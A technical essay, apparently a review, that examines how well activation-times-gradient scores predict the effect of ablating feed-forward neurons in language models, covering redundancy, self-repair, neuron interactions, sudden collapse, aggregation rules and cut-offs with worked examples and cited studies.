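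Within a single answer token, this doesn't change the ranking, because a confident answer shrinks the cross-entropy gradient by the same factor for every neuron. Averaging over a dataset, however, can distort the ranking. Suppose a task has 100 questions, 99 with a margin of 6 and one with a margin of 1. Neuron A adds 3 to the margin on each of the 99 and nothing on the last, while neuron B adds 3 on the last question only. A's average score is 0.0073 and B's is 0.0081, so B ranks higher, even though zeroing A raises the average loss more (by 0.046, compared with 0.018 for B).

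One way around this is to rank neurons within each prompt. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by the absolute value of activation times gradient, using the log-probability of the model's own top prediction in place of a task loss. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt, so confident and uncertain prompts counted equally, and then looked for groups of neurons that recurred over ten million prompts. Another option is to differentiate the margin, which doesn't saturate as the loss does.

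### Do the published reasons for dropping the remainder hold up?

Molchanov and colleagues gave computing time as their main reason for using only the first-order term. In their implementation, the second-order scores of *Optimal Brain Damage* took 30 times as long to compute as Taylor scores, though they accepted that a better implementation might take only 50% longer. Their secondary reason was that the activation function adds little curvature, an argument adapted by Leng and Xiong, and by Xie and colleagues.

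Leng and Xiong's other model, Bloom-7b1, uses GELU, which is curved around zero just as Llama's SwiGLU is. A more basic objection is that all three papers look for curvature in the neuron's own nonlinear function, when the curvature that matters is downstream, in later feed-forward layers, attention, normalisation, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities, and the loss. A neuron's activation is the output of its nonlinear function, and ablation changes that output directly, so the function's shape doesn't affect the result. In the two-neuron example, the score is wrong by a factor of six even though everything between the neurons and the margin is linear.

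ReLU in the later layers would not guarantee a small remainder either. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, but its slope changes at zero, and ablation can push a later neuron's input past that point. For example, if the ablated neuron contributes 3 to a later neuron's input and other neurons contribute −2, the input is 1. The gradient predicts that ablation will lower the later neuron's output by 3, but the output can fall only from 1 to 0.

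Gated layers are more nonlinear. Swish is nearly linear for large positive inputs, so a SwiGLU neuron's activation is then roughly the product of two linear functions of the layer's input. Suppose both factors are 2, and an earlier neuron contributes 1 to each. The gradient predicts that removing the earlier neuron will lower the product by 4, to 0, but it actually falls by 3, to 1.

Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its overall size, so the gradient with respect to a coordinate can be nearly zero even when zeroing that coordinate has a very large effect. For example, dividing the vector $(100, 1)$ by its length, a simple form of normalisation, gives about $(1, 0.01)$. The gradient with respect to the large coordinate is close to zero there, and even halving that coordinate only changes the result to about $(1, 0.02)$, but zeroing it gives $(0, 1)$.

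### Can the ranking survive?

The best defence of the score is that selection uses only the order of the neurons, which can be correct despite large errors in magnitude. In the two-neuron example, both scores are too small by the same factor, so their order is correct. More generally, if neurons act on a single example only through a sum that makes up the margin, a neuron that adds more to it has both a higher signed score and a larger true effect.

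Taking the absolute value weakens this defence. On the confident example, a helpful neuron that adds 3 to the margin has a Taylor score of 0.0074, and a harmful one that subtracts 4 has a score of 0.0099, so the harmful neuron ranks higher. But removing the helpful neuron raises the loss by 0.046, while removing the harmful one lowers it by only 0.0024, because the loss was only 0.0025 to begin with. The ranking is wrong because the score understates the helpful neuron's effect and overstates the harmful one's.

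So the defence works best for neurons with the same sign, on examples with similar margins, when the path from neuron to output is close to linear. The usual test of whether real models are close enough to those conditions is the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of actual ablation. Integrated gradients and RelP are two attempts to handle curvature better. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path to the baseline value, while RelP replaces the nonlinear operations with linear ones.

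Even a perfect ranking of neurons by their true individual effects would leave out the interactions between them, so none of this justifies using the ranking to select a set.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Two neurons are redundant if either one alone can produce most of their combined effect. The two-neuron example is a mild case of this, since the model still assigns the right answer a probability of 0.953 with one of them removed.

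Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several begins to disrupt the prediction, a pattern the researchers call "redundant voting". Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six changed the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how much two distributions differ, zero if they are identical). Zeroing six random neurons mostly left the divergence close to zero. When the researchers kept only these six and four neurons that rank among the top scorers on more than 20% of prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

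Ablating neurons one at a time would make this group look unimportant. The first-order score did identify it, which counts in the method's favour. A redundant neuron's gradient is small on a confident prompt, but so is every other neuron's, so the redundant neurons can still rank highest. Shilov and colleagues saw the group's joint importance only when they removed its members together.

Self-repair is a more active form of redundancy, in which later components change their behavior after an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. It also found late feed-forward layers that lower the probability of the most likely token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so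 encourages it to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary pretraining text. It found compensation in many later layers of several models, but the compensation was imperfect and noisy. Part of it came from a few feed-forward neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write, and different neurons did this on different prompts.

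Backpropagation captures some self-repair. For example, if a later neuron always cancels a third of an earlier neuron's contribution, the gradient includes that cancellation. But the gradient misses a backup component that becomes active only after the original neuron's contribution has fallen a lot. In that case the Taylor score overstates the effect of removing the original neuron, whereas saturation of the loss makes the score understate it. These two errors can partly cancel, so a close match between the score and ablation doesn't show that both assumptions hold.

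The standard example of backup components comes from attention heads in GPT-2, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and others take over when the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the three primary heads together changed the margin by only 0.28. Ablating the primaries and their backups, eleven heads in all, changed it by 1.30, although the eleven single-head effects add up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the single-head effects. In the two-neuron example the interaction came from the final loss, but these figures are for the margin, which is computed before the loss, so this interaction must come from inside the network.

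### Interactions in both directions

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact counterpart to the second-order formula. They prove that the effect of changing a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. Two neurons have one interaction term, which is 0.598 in the worked example. Twelve neurons have 4,083, and the top tenth of a language model's neurons have too many to compute.

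They study activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, and show when interactions will be small. The interaction between a component and the rest of the model is the product of how much the component changes, how much the rest changes, and the average curvature of the network after them. It is zero if the later network is linear over the relevant range. This fits the objection to the ReLU argument above, because the interaction depends on downstream curvature. Artificial test networks can therefore be misleading. Of 129 small programs that researchers had compiled into transformers to test interpretability methods, 99 showed practically no interactions of this kind, and the other 30 showed them on only some inputs.

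In GPT-2 small, on the same name task, single effects failed to predict joint ones in several ways. One backup head's effect on the margin grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated. Another hurt the task in the intact model (−0.36) but helped it after the name movers were ablated (+0.24), so even the sign of a head's effect can change when other heads are removed. Heads that work in sequence were double counted, as in the chain example. In all 36 pairs of a head that passes on position information and a head that uses it, ablating either head reduced the other's effect. But three of the backup heads had almost the same effect with or without the name movers, so the label "backup" doesn't guarantee an interaction.

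Removing more components can even do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads known to handle the task lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin slightly while the 26 were present, but pushed the output towards the wrong name once the 26 were removed. Shilov and colleagues' data on "an" show something similar. Zeroing nearly all the neurons in the six layers gave a median divergence of 3.15, compared with 4.99 from zeroing the six neurons alone.

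### Sudden collapse

The most extreme failure of additivity comes from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They added random noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and then zeroed them cumulatively from the top until perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. Perplexity stayed near normal until the last unit in the set was zeroed, then rose sharply.

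For Llama-3.2-1B, they tested every combination of the four critical units. The last column converts their perplexities into loss.

| Units zeroed | Perplexity | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 0.24–0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.4 |

The four single effects add up to a rise of 0.09, less than a hundredth of the joint effect. The combined effect of three units is already about four times the sum of their single effects, but those figures give no reason to expect the much larger increase from adding the fourth.

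Qin and colleagues also scaled the critical units instead of zeroing them. For the seven units in Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity was 5.54 at normal activation, 5.52 at 80% of normal, 6.09 at 50%, 2,194 at 30%, and 3.85 million at zero. Converting perplexity to loss and extrapolating linearly from the values at 100% and 80% gives a decrease of about 0.02 when the units are zeroed, but zeroing them actually raises the loss by 13.5. Reversing the sign of the activations, a bigger change than zeroing them, gave a perplexity of only 25.8.

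This pattern looks much like the normalisation example, in which the size of a dominant coordinate matters more than its sign. Qin and colleagues reject normalisation as the cause because removing it from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse. But the other layers were still normalised in each test, so normalisation could still be the cause.

These results call for some caution as evidence about task-sensitive neurons. The search targets sets that break the model, and the damage is general. Three 70-billion-scale models scored zero on all seven benchmarks afterwards. The units may also differ from feed-forward neurons as defined here. Most lie in the output projection, and the count of 1.1 billion "neurons" in a 72-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times the number of hidden activations in its feed-forward layers, so some are probably coordinates of a layer's output. Removing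 Leng and Xiong's top tenth evidently did not cause such a collapse, because the model still answered most classification questions.

The warning about relying on gradients still applies. Qin and colleagues ranked units by gradient size alone, and masking up to 1,000 of them produced a limited rise in perplexity that soon levelled off. A first-order score also multiplies the gradient by the activation, which may help with very large activations, but it can't detect that the loss would change sharply further away if the gradient is near zero at the current activation.

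### Where effects nearly do add up

The independence assumption can hold well for small groups of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, using two-option questions that asked for capital cities. The neurons were chosen partly by ablation and partly by a first-order score. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the subsets' effects with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00, and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably.

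Yavuz then tested two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, and replaced activations with their values on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). In three models with one to two billion parameters, adding up single effects still explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. The slopes were around 0.8, so a group's effect was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the threshold. Effects grew smoothly with the number of neurons, without the sudden jumps that Qin and colleagues saw.

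The contrast comes partly from what was measured. Yavuz reports margins, and the two-neuron example shows that the loss can be far from additive even when margins are perfectly additive. Accuracy changes even more abruptly, because an answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. Flipping the answer to the *Lion King* question took four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third, and any smaller subset would have left accuracy unchanged. Yavuz also changed only a dozen neurons, at a single token position. Additivity there is weak evidence about removing 35,000 neurons at every position, which moves each activation, and everything that depends on it, much further from its normal range.

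Whatever they assumed in the derivation, Molchanov and colleagues allowed for dependence between parameters in practice. They removed one feature map at a time, then trained the network a little and recomputed the scores before the next removal. In the two-neuron example, removing the first neuron leaves a margin of 3, and recomputing raises the second neuron's score from 0.0074 to 0.142. The new score is 19 times the original but still well below 0.645, the amount by which removing the second neuron would now increase the loss. Leng and Xiong instead select all their neurons at once from a single ranking. Updating the ranking after every removal would take a new forward and backward pass for each neuron removed, which would bring back most of the computation that the Taylor score avoids.

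## From per-token scores to a set of neurons

A backward pass gives one product of activation and gradient for every neuron at every token. Llama-2-7b has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so a thousand examples of 200 tokens each give about 70 billion products. Turning these products into a list of neurons requires several choices that don't follow from the derivation, and some of them greatly change the list.

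### The procedure

1. Choose examples of the task and a loss that measures how well the model answers them.
2. Run the model forwards on an example and store every neuron's activation at every token.
3. Run backpropagation from the loss to get the gradient for each of those activations.
4. Multiply each activation by its gradient, keeping the sign.
5. Combine the products into one score per neuron, first over the tokens of each example and then over the examples.
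6. Rescale the scores within each layer, if scores from different layers aren't comparable.
7. Rank the neurons and keep those that pass a cut-off.

Steps 2 to 4 are mechanical, apart from the definition of a neuron. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon et al., 2025) scores the output of the gate matrix before Swish is applied, rather than the activation $h_j$. Swish of zero is zero, so zeroing the gate output also zeroes $h_j$, and removing the neuron has the same effect under either definition. The first-order estimates of that effect still differ. If the gate output is −2, Swish gives −0.24 and has a slope of −0.09 there. The gate-based score then contains the factor −2 × −0.09 = +0.18, while the score based on $h_j$ contains −0.24. The remaining factors are identical, so the two scores have opposite signs, and only one of them indicates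 that the neuron helps.

### Examples and loss

Neurons should be tested on different examples from those used to select them, or the selection may just reflect quirks of the data. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, scored neurons on the training splits of seven benchmarks and tested them on the held-out splits. Yamamoto and colleagues, who were looking for neurons behind knowledge of different cultures, scored neurons on questions about food, work and sport, and tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. The amount of scoring data varies widely. Yamamoto and colleagues used 12,701 questions, while Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, used five per task, each in three versions with the answer options shuffled.

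The loss determines which neurons count as helpful. On a multiple-choice question, a neuron that raises the logits of A, B, C and D equally makes the model more likely to reply with a letter, but doesn't help it choose between them. Under cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, this neuron still counts as helpful. Li and colleagues avoid this by computing the probability of the right letter among the four options only. Yamamoto and colleagues instead score every neuron a second time on prompts that contain the answer options but no question, and subtract the second score from the first.

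Several papers differentiate the probability $P$ of the right answer instead of its logarithm. On one example with a single answer token this leaves the ranking unchanged, but it changes how much each example counts in the average. Yamamoto and colleagues also multiply each example's score by $P$, on the grounds that confident correct answers carry more reliable information. For a question with two options, the slope with respect to the margin shows the effect:

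| Probability of right answer | Cross-entropy: $1-P$ | Probability: $P(1-P)$ | Weighted by $P$ again: $P^2(1-P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.147 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

Unlike cross-entropy, the weighted version gives almost no weight to questions the model gets wrong, which seems right if the aim is to find neurons that carry out a task successfully. But it doesn't treat confident answers as Yamamoto and colleagues intended, because the slopes for those answers are so small that multiplying them by a number close to 1 leaves them small. Questions with a probability of around two-thirds dominate instead.

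### Adding up over tokens and examples

Suppose neuron A has products of +0.30 and −0.28 at the two tokens of a short text, and neuron B has −0.10 at both.

| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the absolute values | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Which of the two neurons ranks higher depends on the rule for combining per-token scores. Only the absolute value of the sum corresponds to removing a neuron at every token. Zeroing neuron A at both tokens is the same as lowering one shared multiplier on its activations from 1 to 0, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that multiplier is the signed sum of the per-token scores. To first order, removing neuron A lowers the loss by 0.30 through the first token and raises it by 0.28 through the second, for a net decrease of 0.02.

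The sum of absolute values, 0.58, is the gap between the predicted effects of zeroing neuron A at the first token only and at the second token only. No single removal corresponds to it. It describes how strongly the neuron acts at individual tokens, even if its effects offset each other. One argument for using it is that near-perfect cancellation is fragile, since each of the two products has its own Taylor remainder and a modest error in either would far exceed the net score of 0.02. But if an experiment then zeroes the neurons at every token, the sum of absolute values does not estimate the effect of doing so.

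Yamamoto and colleagues instead take the highest product across tokens, because cultural content isn't present in every token of a question. They set the signs so that a positive product means the neuron helps. For the products above, this would give neuron A a score of 0.28 and neuron B a score of 0.10. Neuron A would rank first because of one token, and the harm it does at the other would not count.

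Some effects cancel before any of these rules apply. If the answer has several tokens, the loss is a sum over them, and the gradient for an earlier activation combines its effects on all of them. If increasing an activation lowers the loss on one answer token and raises it equally on another, the gradient is zero. Separating the two effects would take a backward pass for each answer token.

Averaging a neuron's per-token products instead of adding them makes its score depend on text length. Molchanov and colleagues average over the positions in an image's feature map, which is harmless within a layer because all its maps have the same number of positions, but texts vary in length. A neuron with a product of −0.3 at one token and zero elsewhere gets a score of 0.03 in a ten-token text and 0.003 in a hundred-token text, although removing it has the same predicted effect on both.

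When combining scores across examples, however, there is a good reason to drop the sign. As the Fisher argument showed, even when products average to zero over a dataset, their squares can still indicate that removing the neuron would hurt. The squared quantity is the derivative with respect to the neuron's multiplier on a whole example, which is already a signed sum over tokens, so the argument supports keeping signs within an example and dropping them only between examples. Molchanov and colleagues' formula does this by taking the absolute value of each image's average and then averaging over images. Xie and colleagues put the absolute value inside their sum and divide by the number of training examples, but their formula doesn't show how the tokens of one sentence combine.

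### What the absolute value hides

Because the Taylor score drops the sign, the high-scoring neurons can include both neurons that help the task and neurons that hinder it. If all of them are zeroed together, the benefit of removing the harmful neurons offsets part of the damage from removing the helpful ones.

Onami and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability, average the signed results over all examples, and select the neurons with the highest averages. Harmful neurons therefore rank at the bottom. Li and colleagues make one list of helpful neurons and one of harmful neurons, and discard any neuron that ranks among the most helpful for one example and among the most harmful for another.

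In a signed average, opposite effects on different examples cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore reports both signed and absolute versions of its scores, which measure how one component of a model influences another.

Keeping both a signed and an absolute total would be easy for neurons too. It takes two numbers per neuron, or about 700,000 for Llama-2-7b, and no extra passes through the model. The ratio of the signed total to the absolute one would then show how consistent a neuron's effect on the loss is. A ratio near 1 or −1 means that the neuron changes the loss in the same direction on nearly every example, and a ratio near 0 means that its effects mostly cancel.

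### Scoring only some tokens

Another option is to ignore most tokens. *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song et al., 2024) proposes "causal gradient variation with special tokens" (CGVST), which takes gradients only at a few special tokens that matter most while the model processes the task. The paper argues that most tokens in a prompt are redundant for the task, and that including them brings in neurons that respond to language in general.

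This is plausible for long prompts, where instructions and filler can contribute most of the terms in a sum. But the score then estimates the effect of removing a neuron at the special tokens only, so zeroing the neuron at every token tests a different effect from the one the score estimates. The score can also miss neurons that matter at earlier tokens. Meng and colleagues found that the middle feed-forward layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name, well before the answer. A neuron with a product of −0.20 at the word "Dublin" and zero at every other token of the question scores 0.20 if all tokens count and zero if only the final one does. Which tokens to keep therefore depends on where in the prompt the model does the relevant computation, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out.

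### Scaling between layers

Molchanov and colleagues found that their raw scores ranked feature maps well within a layer but badly across layers. They compared the scores with actual ablation in VGG-16, an image network fine-tuned to recognise 200 species of bird. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.73 within layers, but was only 0.14 across all layers together. They then divided each score by the $\ell_2$ norm of its layer, the square root of the sum of squared scores:

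$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{k} s_k^2}}$$

where $k$ runs over all the maps in the same layer as $j$. With this change the correlation across layers rose to 0.73. Dividing by the sum of the scores gave 0.71, and stretching each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1 gave 0.67. The four other combinations of network and dataset that they tried showed the same pattern, with raw correlations between 0.02 and 0.37 and normalised ones between 0.55 and 0.78.

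A ranking by activation size needs rescaling because typical activation sizes differ between layers. Activation times gradient estimates a change in loss in every layer, so it is odd that the Taylor score needs rescaling too. Averaging over positions may be part of the reason. The first layer of VGG-16 has about 50,000 positions per map and the last convolutional layer has 196, so averaging instead of adding shrinks the first layer's scores 256 times more. Yet the ablations showed that the typical map became *less* important with depth. The paper doesn't settle whether averaging contributes. It reports only that the raw score "ranks first layers higher", which could mean either more or less important, because the most important map has rank 1 in its numbering.

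In a transformer, all layers process the same number of tokens, so this distortion can't arise, but others can, such as a Taylor remainder that grows with the number of nonlinear operations between a neuron and the loss. The VGG-16 result makes normalisation worth testing in a language model, but it is weak evidence that normalisation helps there. Normalisation can also hide real differences between layers. If one layer has scores of 4 and 3 and another has 0.04 and 0.03, dividing each pair by its norm gives 0.8 and 0.6 for both. A task that depended a hundred times more on the first layer would then appear to depend equally on both.

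Ranking neurons within each layer removes the problem of scale. Xie and colleagues do this, taking the same share of neurons from every layer. In Llama-2-7b, a tenth of each layer is about 1,100 neurons, whereas a tenth of the whole model could include several thousand from one layer and almost none from another. But ranking within layers can't show where in the model a task's neurons are concentrated, because it always selects them evenly across layers. Yamamoto and colleagues report that neurons for cultural knowledge are concentrated in shallow to middle feed-forward layers. This finding requires ranking neurons across layers, so it is only as reliable as the comparison of scores between layers.

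### Cut-offs

Leng and Xiong's top-$k$% rule, with $k = 10$, selects the same number of neurons for every task, which makes the lists easy to compare. The size of a list therefore doesn't indicate how many neurons a task needs. In Llama-2-7b, the rule would select about 35,000 neurons even for a task that relied on 500.

Adding neurons until their scores sum to a chosen predicted rise in loss might give a more informative cut-off, but this relies on the independence assumption, which is unreliable for large sets. For that reason, *GLASS* (2025), which uses the same score to prune feed-forward neurons, treats the score only as a ranking heuristic.

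Onami and colleagues rejected a fixed score threshold because the right value could differ between tasks. Instead, they compared selecting the top 0.3%, 0.5% and 1% of neurons. Zeroing the top 1% for one task reduced performance on nearly every task to almost zero. They attribute this to selecting too many generally important neurons. They chose 0.5%, which showed task-specific neurons most clearly. They describe only a training split and a test split, so they seem to have chosen the percentage using the same test results they report. That would make the neurons look somewhat more task-specific than they are. They also tried removing from each task's list the neurons selected for all seven tasks. This removed none of the 1,305 neurons selected in GPT-OSS-20B, but 2,055 of the 5,570 selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

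Their percentages aren't comparable with Leng and Xiong's. A list of 5,570 neurons at 0.5% implies a total of about 1.1 million, but the Llama model has only 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the sense used here. The larger total fits counting each output of the gate matrix, the up matrix and three attention matrices as a separate neuron. One hidden coordinate could then appear on the list twice.

Yamamoto and colleagues chose the percentage in a more principled way. In one model, they zeroed an increasing share of the top-ranked feed-forward neurons and measured scores on cultural and general benchmarks. Up to about 1%, cultural scores fell much faster than general ones. Beyond that, both fell at the same rate, which suggested that the additional neurons were no longer specific to culture. They therefore set the cut-off at 1%. From this list they removed the top 1% of neurons on a control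 task in which the answer is always a country named in the passage, to exclude neurons that merely respond to country names.

A relative threshold compares a neuron with itself across tasks instead of comparing it with other neurons. Xie and colleagues first averaged each neuron's importance over all language pairs and made the top 90% in each layer general neurons, shared by every pair. They assigned each remaining neuron $i$ to every pair $m$ for which its importance $\Theta^m(i)$ exceeded

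$$\lambda(i) = k \times \max_m \Theta^m(i)$$

Here $k$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, not a percentage as in Leng and Xiong's rule. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.7, so a neuron with importances of 10, 8 and 5 for three pairs has a threshold of 7 and is assigned to the first two. When $k$ is close to 1, each neuron is assigned only to the pair for which its importance is highest, and when $k$ is 0, it is shared among all pairs. Xie and colleagues varied both $k$ and the share of general neurons, and translation quality peaked at 0.7 and 90% respectively.

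Differences in scale between layers don't affect this rule, because multiplying all of a neuron's importances by the same number changes nothing, but differences in scale between tasks do. If the loss on one language pair is steeper, so that every neuron scores 2 there and 1 on a second pair, the threshold is 1.4 for every neuron and the rule assigns all of them to the first pair. Dividing each task's scores by their total beforehand would prevent this. The rule also assigns every neuron to at least one pair, even if its importance is negligible for all of them.

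To find neurons specific to one country, Yamamoto and colleagues combine both kinds of rule. They take the 0.3% of neurons that score highest on that country's questions, then drop any neuron whose score there is less than half a standard deviation above its average over 16 countries. The second requirement is mild, since a neuron whose scores were normally distributed across countries would pass it for about five of the 16.

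### Choices that papers don't report

Leng and Xiong define the score for a single neuron output and then select the top $k$% of neurons. Their formula has no sum over tokens or examples. They don't mention normalising by layer or say whether they rank neurons across the whole model or within each layer, although "top $k$%" most naturally means the whole model. Onami and colleagues average over examples, but their formula has one activation per neuron for each example and doesn't make clear how they combine tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues, by contrast, state their rules for both tokens and examples.

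Two teams could follow the same published formula but rank neurons A and B in opposite orders, only because they take the absolute value at different points. Leng and Xiong acknowledge part of the problem in their limitations section, saying they used "empirical values" for the hyperparameters of neuron identification without analysing them in detail. The choice of 10% is the clearest case, since their deactivation tests don't try any other percentage.

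## How closely the scores match actual ablation

Researchers have compared Taylor scores with exhaustive ablation in image networks. In language models, the evidence comes from whole components, random samples of neurons, and units that resemble neurons.

### The cost of ablating every neuron

Ablating the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7b one at a time takes one forward pass over the task data for each neuron, while computing the Taylor scores for all of them takes one forward and one backward pass in total. A backward pass needs about twice the computation of a forward pass, so exhaustive ablation needs roughly 117,000 times as much computation as Taylor scoring.

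In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured an average of 0.149 seconds for the gradient computation on this model. If the forward pass takes a third of that, ablating every neuron one at a time would take almost five hours for a single prompt and about 200 days for a thousand. Restarting each run at the ablated layer would save around half that time.

### Feature maps in image networks

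Molchanov and colleagues could ablate every feature map in 2016 because even VGG-16 had only 4,224 of them. They ranked the maps by the absolute change in loss, then compared this ranking with the Taylor ranking and several other rankings that take little compute. The table gives the rank correlations within layers, averaged over layers.

| Network and dataset | Taylor score | Optimal Brain Damage | Mean activation | Weight norm |
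|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The Taylor score did best in the first four rows, where the team had fine-tuned a large network on a small, specialised dataset. In the last row, AlexNet used the large general dataset it was originally trained on, and the Taylor score only tied with *Optimal Brain Damage* and barely beat the weight norm, which uses no data. It isn't obvious which of these cases is closer to a general-purpose language model scored on a single task.

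For VGG-16 on birds, the rank correlation was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.90 in the second, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and rose to 0.77 in the last. The first layer has the most nonlinear operations between its maps and the loss, so its high correlation suggests that errors don't simply build up with the number of those operations. This evidence is indirect, because a rank correlation also depends on how widely the true effects are spread.

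Even with a correlation of 0.73, the two rankings can select quite different neurons. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the top tenths of the rankings would share about half of their members at that correlation and about two-fifths at 0.58.

### Whole components in transformers

The lowest figures for transformers come from *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small models to reverse or sort sequences of integers. Each model had 16 attention heads and four feed-forward layers, and Ye ranked these 20 components by gradient and by how far accuracy fell after ablation, on sequences longer than those used in training.

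| Task | Correlation with mean ablation | Correlation with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The sorting models varied widely. Ye trained ten from different random starting points, and their correlations with mean ablation ran from −0.18 to 0.64.

Ye scored whole components by the size of the gradient for their weights, without multiplying by an activation, so these numbers don't measure the accuracy of the Taylor score. The activation factor seems to matter, since Shilov and colleagues found that selecting neurons by gradient alone worked worse than selecting them by activation times gradient.

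The sorting result is also weaker evidence against gradients than it appears. The gradient overrated mainly heads in the second of the four layers. Removing one overrated component alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. (Ye's statement that joint ablation did 14 times the predicted damage comes from dividing 43.8 by 3.1, so it compares the joint drop with the average single drop, not with the *sum* of the single drops.) The components were redundant, like the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, so single ablation understated their importance. When Ye removed two components at a time from the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points for the most overrated pair and 13.9 for the most underrated pair. On reversal, the underrated pair caused the larger drop, at 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the overrated pair.

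In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that gradients and ablation measure different things, not the same importance with noise. A gradient is the slope of the loss at the model's current state, while ablation moves the model to a distant state, so the two need not agree unless the move is tiny or the loss has a very simple shape. In the transformers they tested, the size of a layer's gradient had an average rank correlation of 0.47 with the effect of bypassing the layer, and −0.66 with how much fine-tuning changed the layer's weights.

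This argument is right about gradients, but it applies less to the Taylor score, which multiplies the gradient by the distance to zero to estimate the effect of ablation. Abbes and colleagues expand the effect of ablation in the same way, with gradient times weight as the first term. They expect the curvature term to dominate this first term because removing a whole layer is a very large change. Removing one of the 11,008 neurons in a layer is a much smaller change.

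Attribution patching provides more direct evidence. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between an activation and its value on a contrasting input, to estimate the effect of swapping one for the other. With zero as the replacement value, it would be the signed Taylor estimate. The results vary a lot:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically about twice the true effects.
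- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.97 in one robot-control model. In another, the method predicted its largest positive effect for a type of change whose actual effect was negative.
- Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested five families of language models with up to 9 billion parameters and traced most of the error to nonlinearity downstream of the patched component. Correcting for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

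### How linear is the output in one neuron's activation?

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing individual feed-forward neurons. They gave seven models factual questions with one-token answers, shifted one neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They call the slope of the line that best fits these measurements the neuron empirical gradient.

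A neuron was counted as linear if shifts in its activation between −2 and 2 had an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 with the change in probability. By this standard, 97% of sampled neurons were linear in Llama-2-7b, 95% in Llama-3.1-8B and 92% in Llama-2-70B, but only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing a neuron whose activation is 1.5 shifts it by −1.5, so the tested range covers zeroing any neuron with an activation between −2 and 2.

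The threshold is fairly loose, however, so a neuron can count as "linear" even when removing it has less than half the effect the gradient predicts. Suppose a shift of $x$ changes the output by $x + 0.3x^2$, in arbitrary units. The correlation over ±2 is about 0.95, so the neuron passes. The gradient at zero shift is 1, which predicts a change of −2 for a shift of −2, but the actual change is −0.8.

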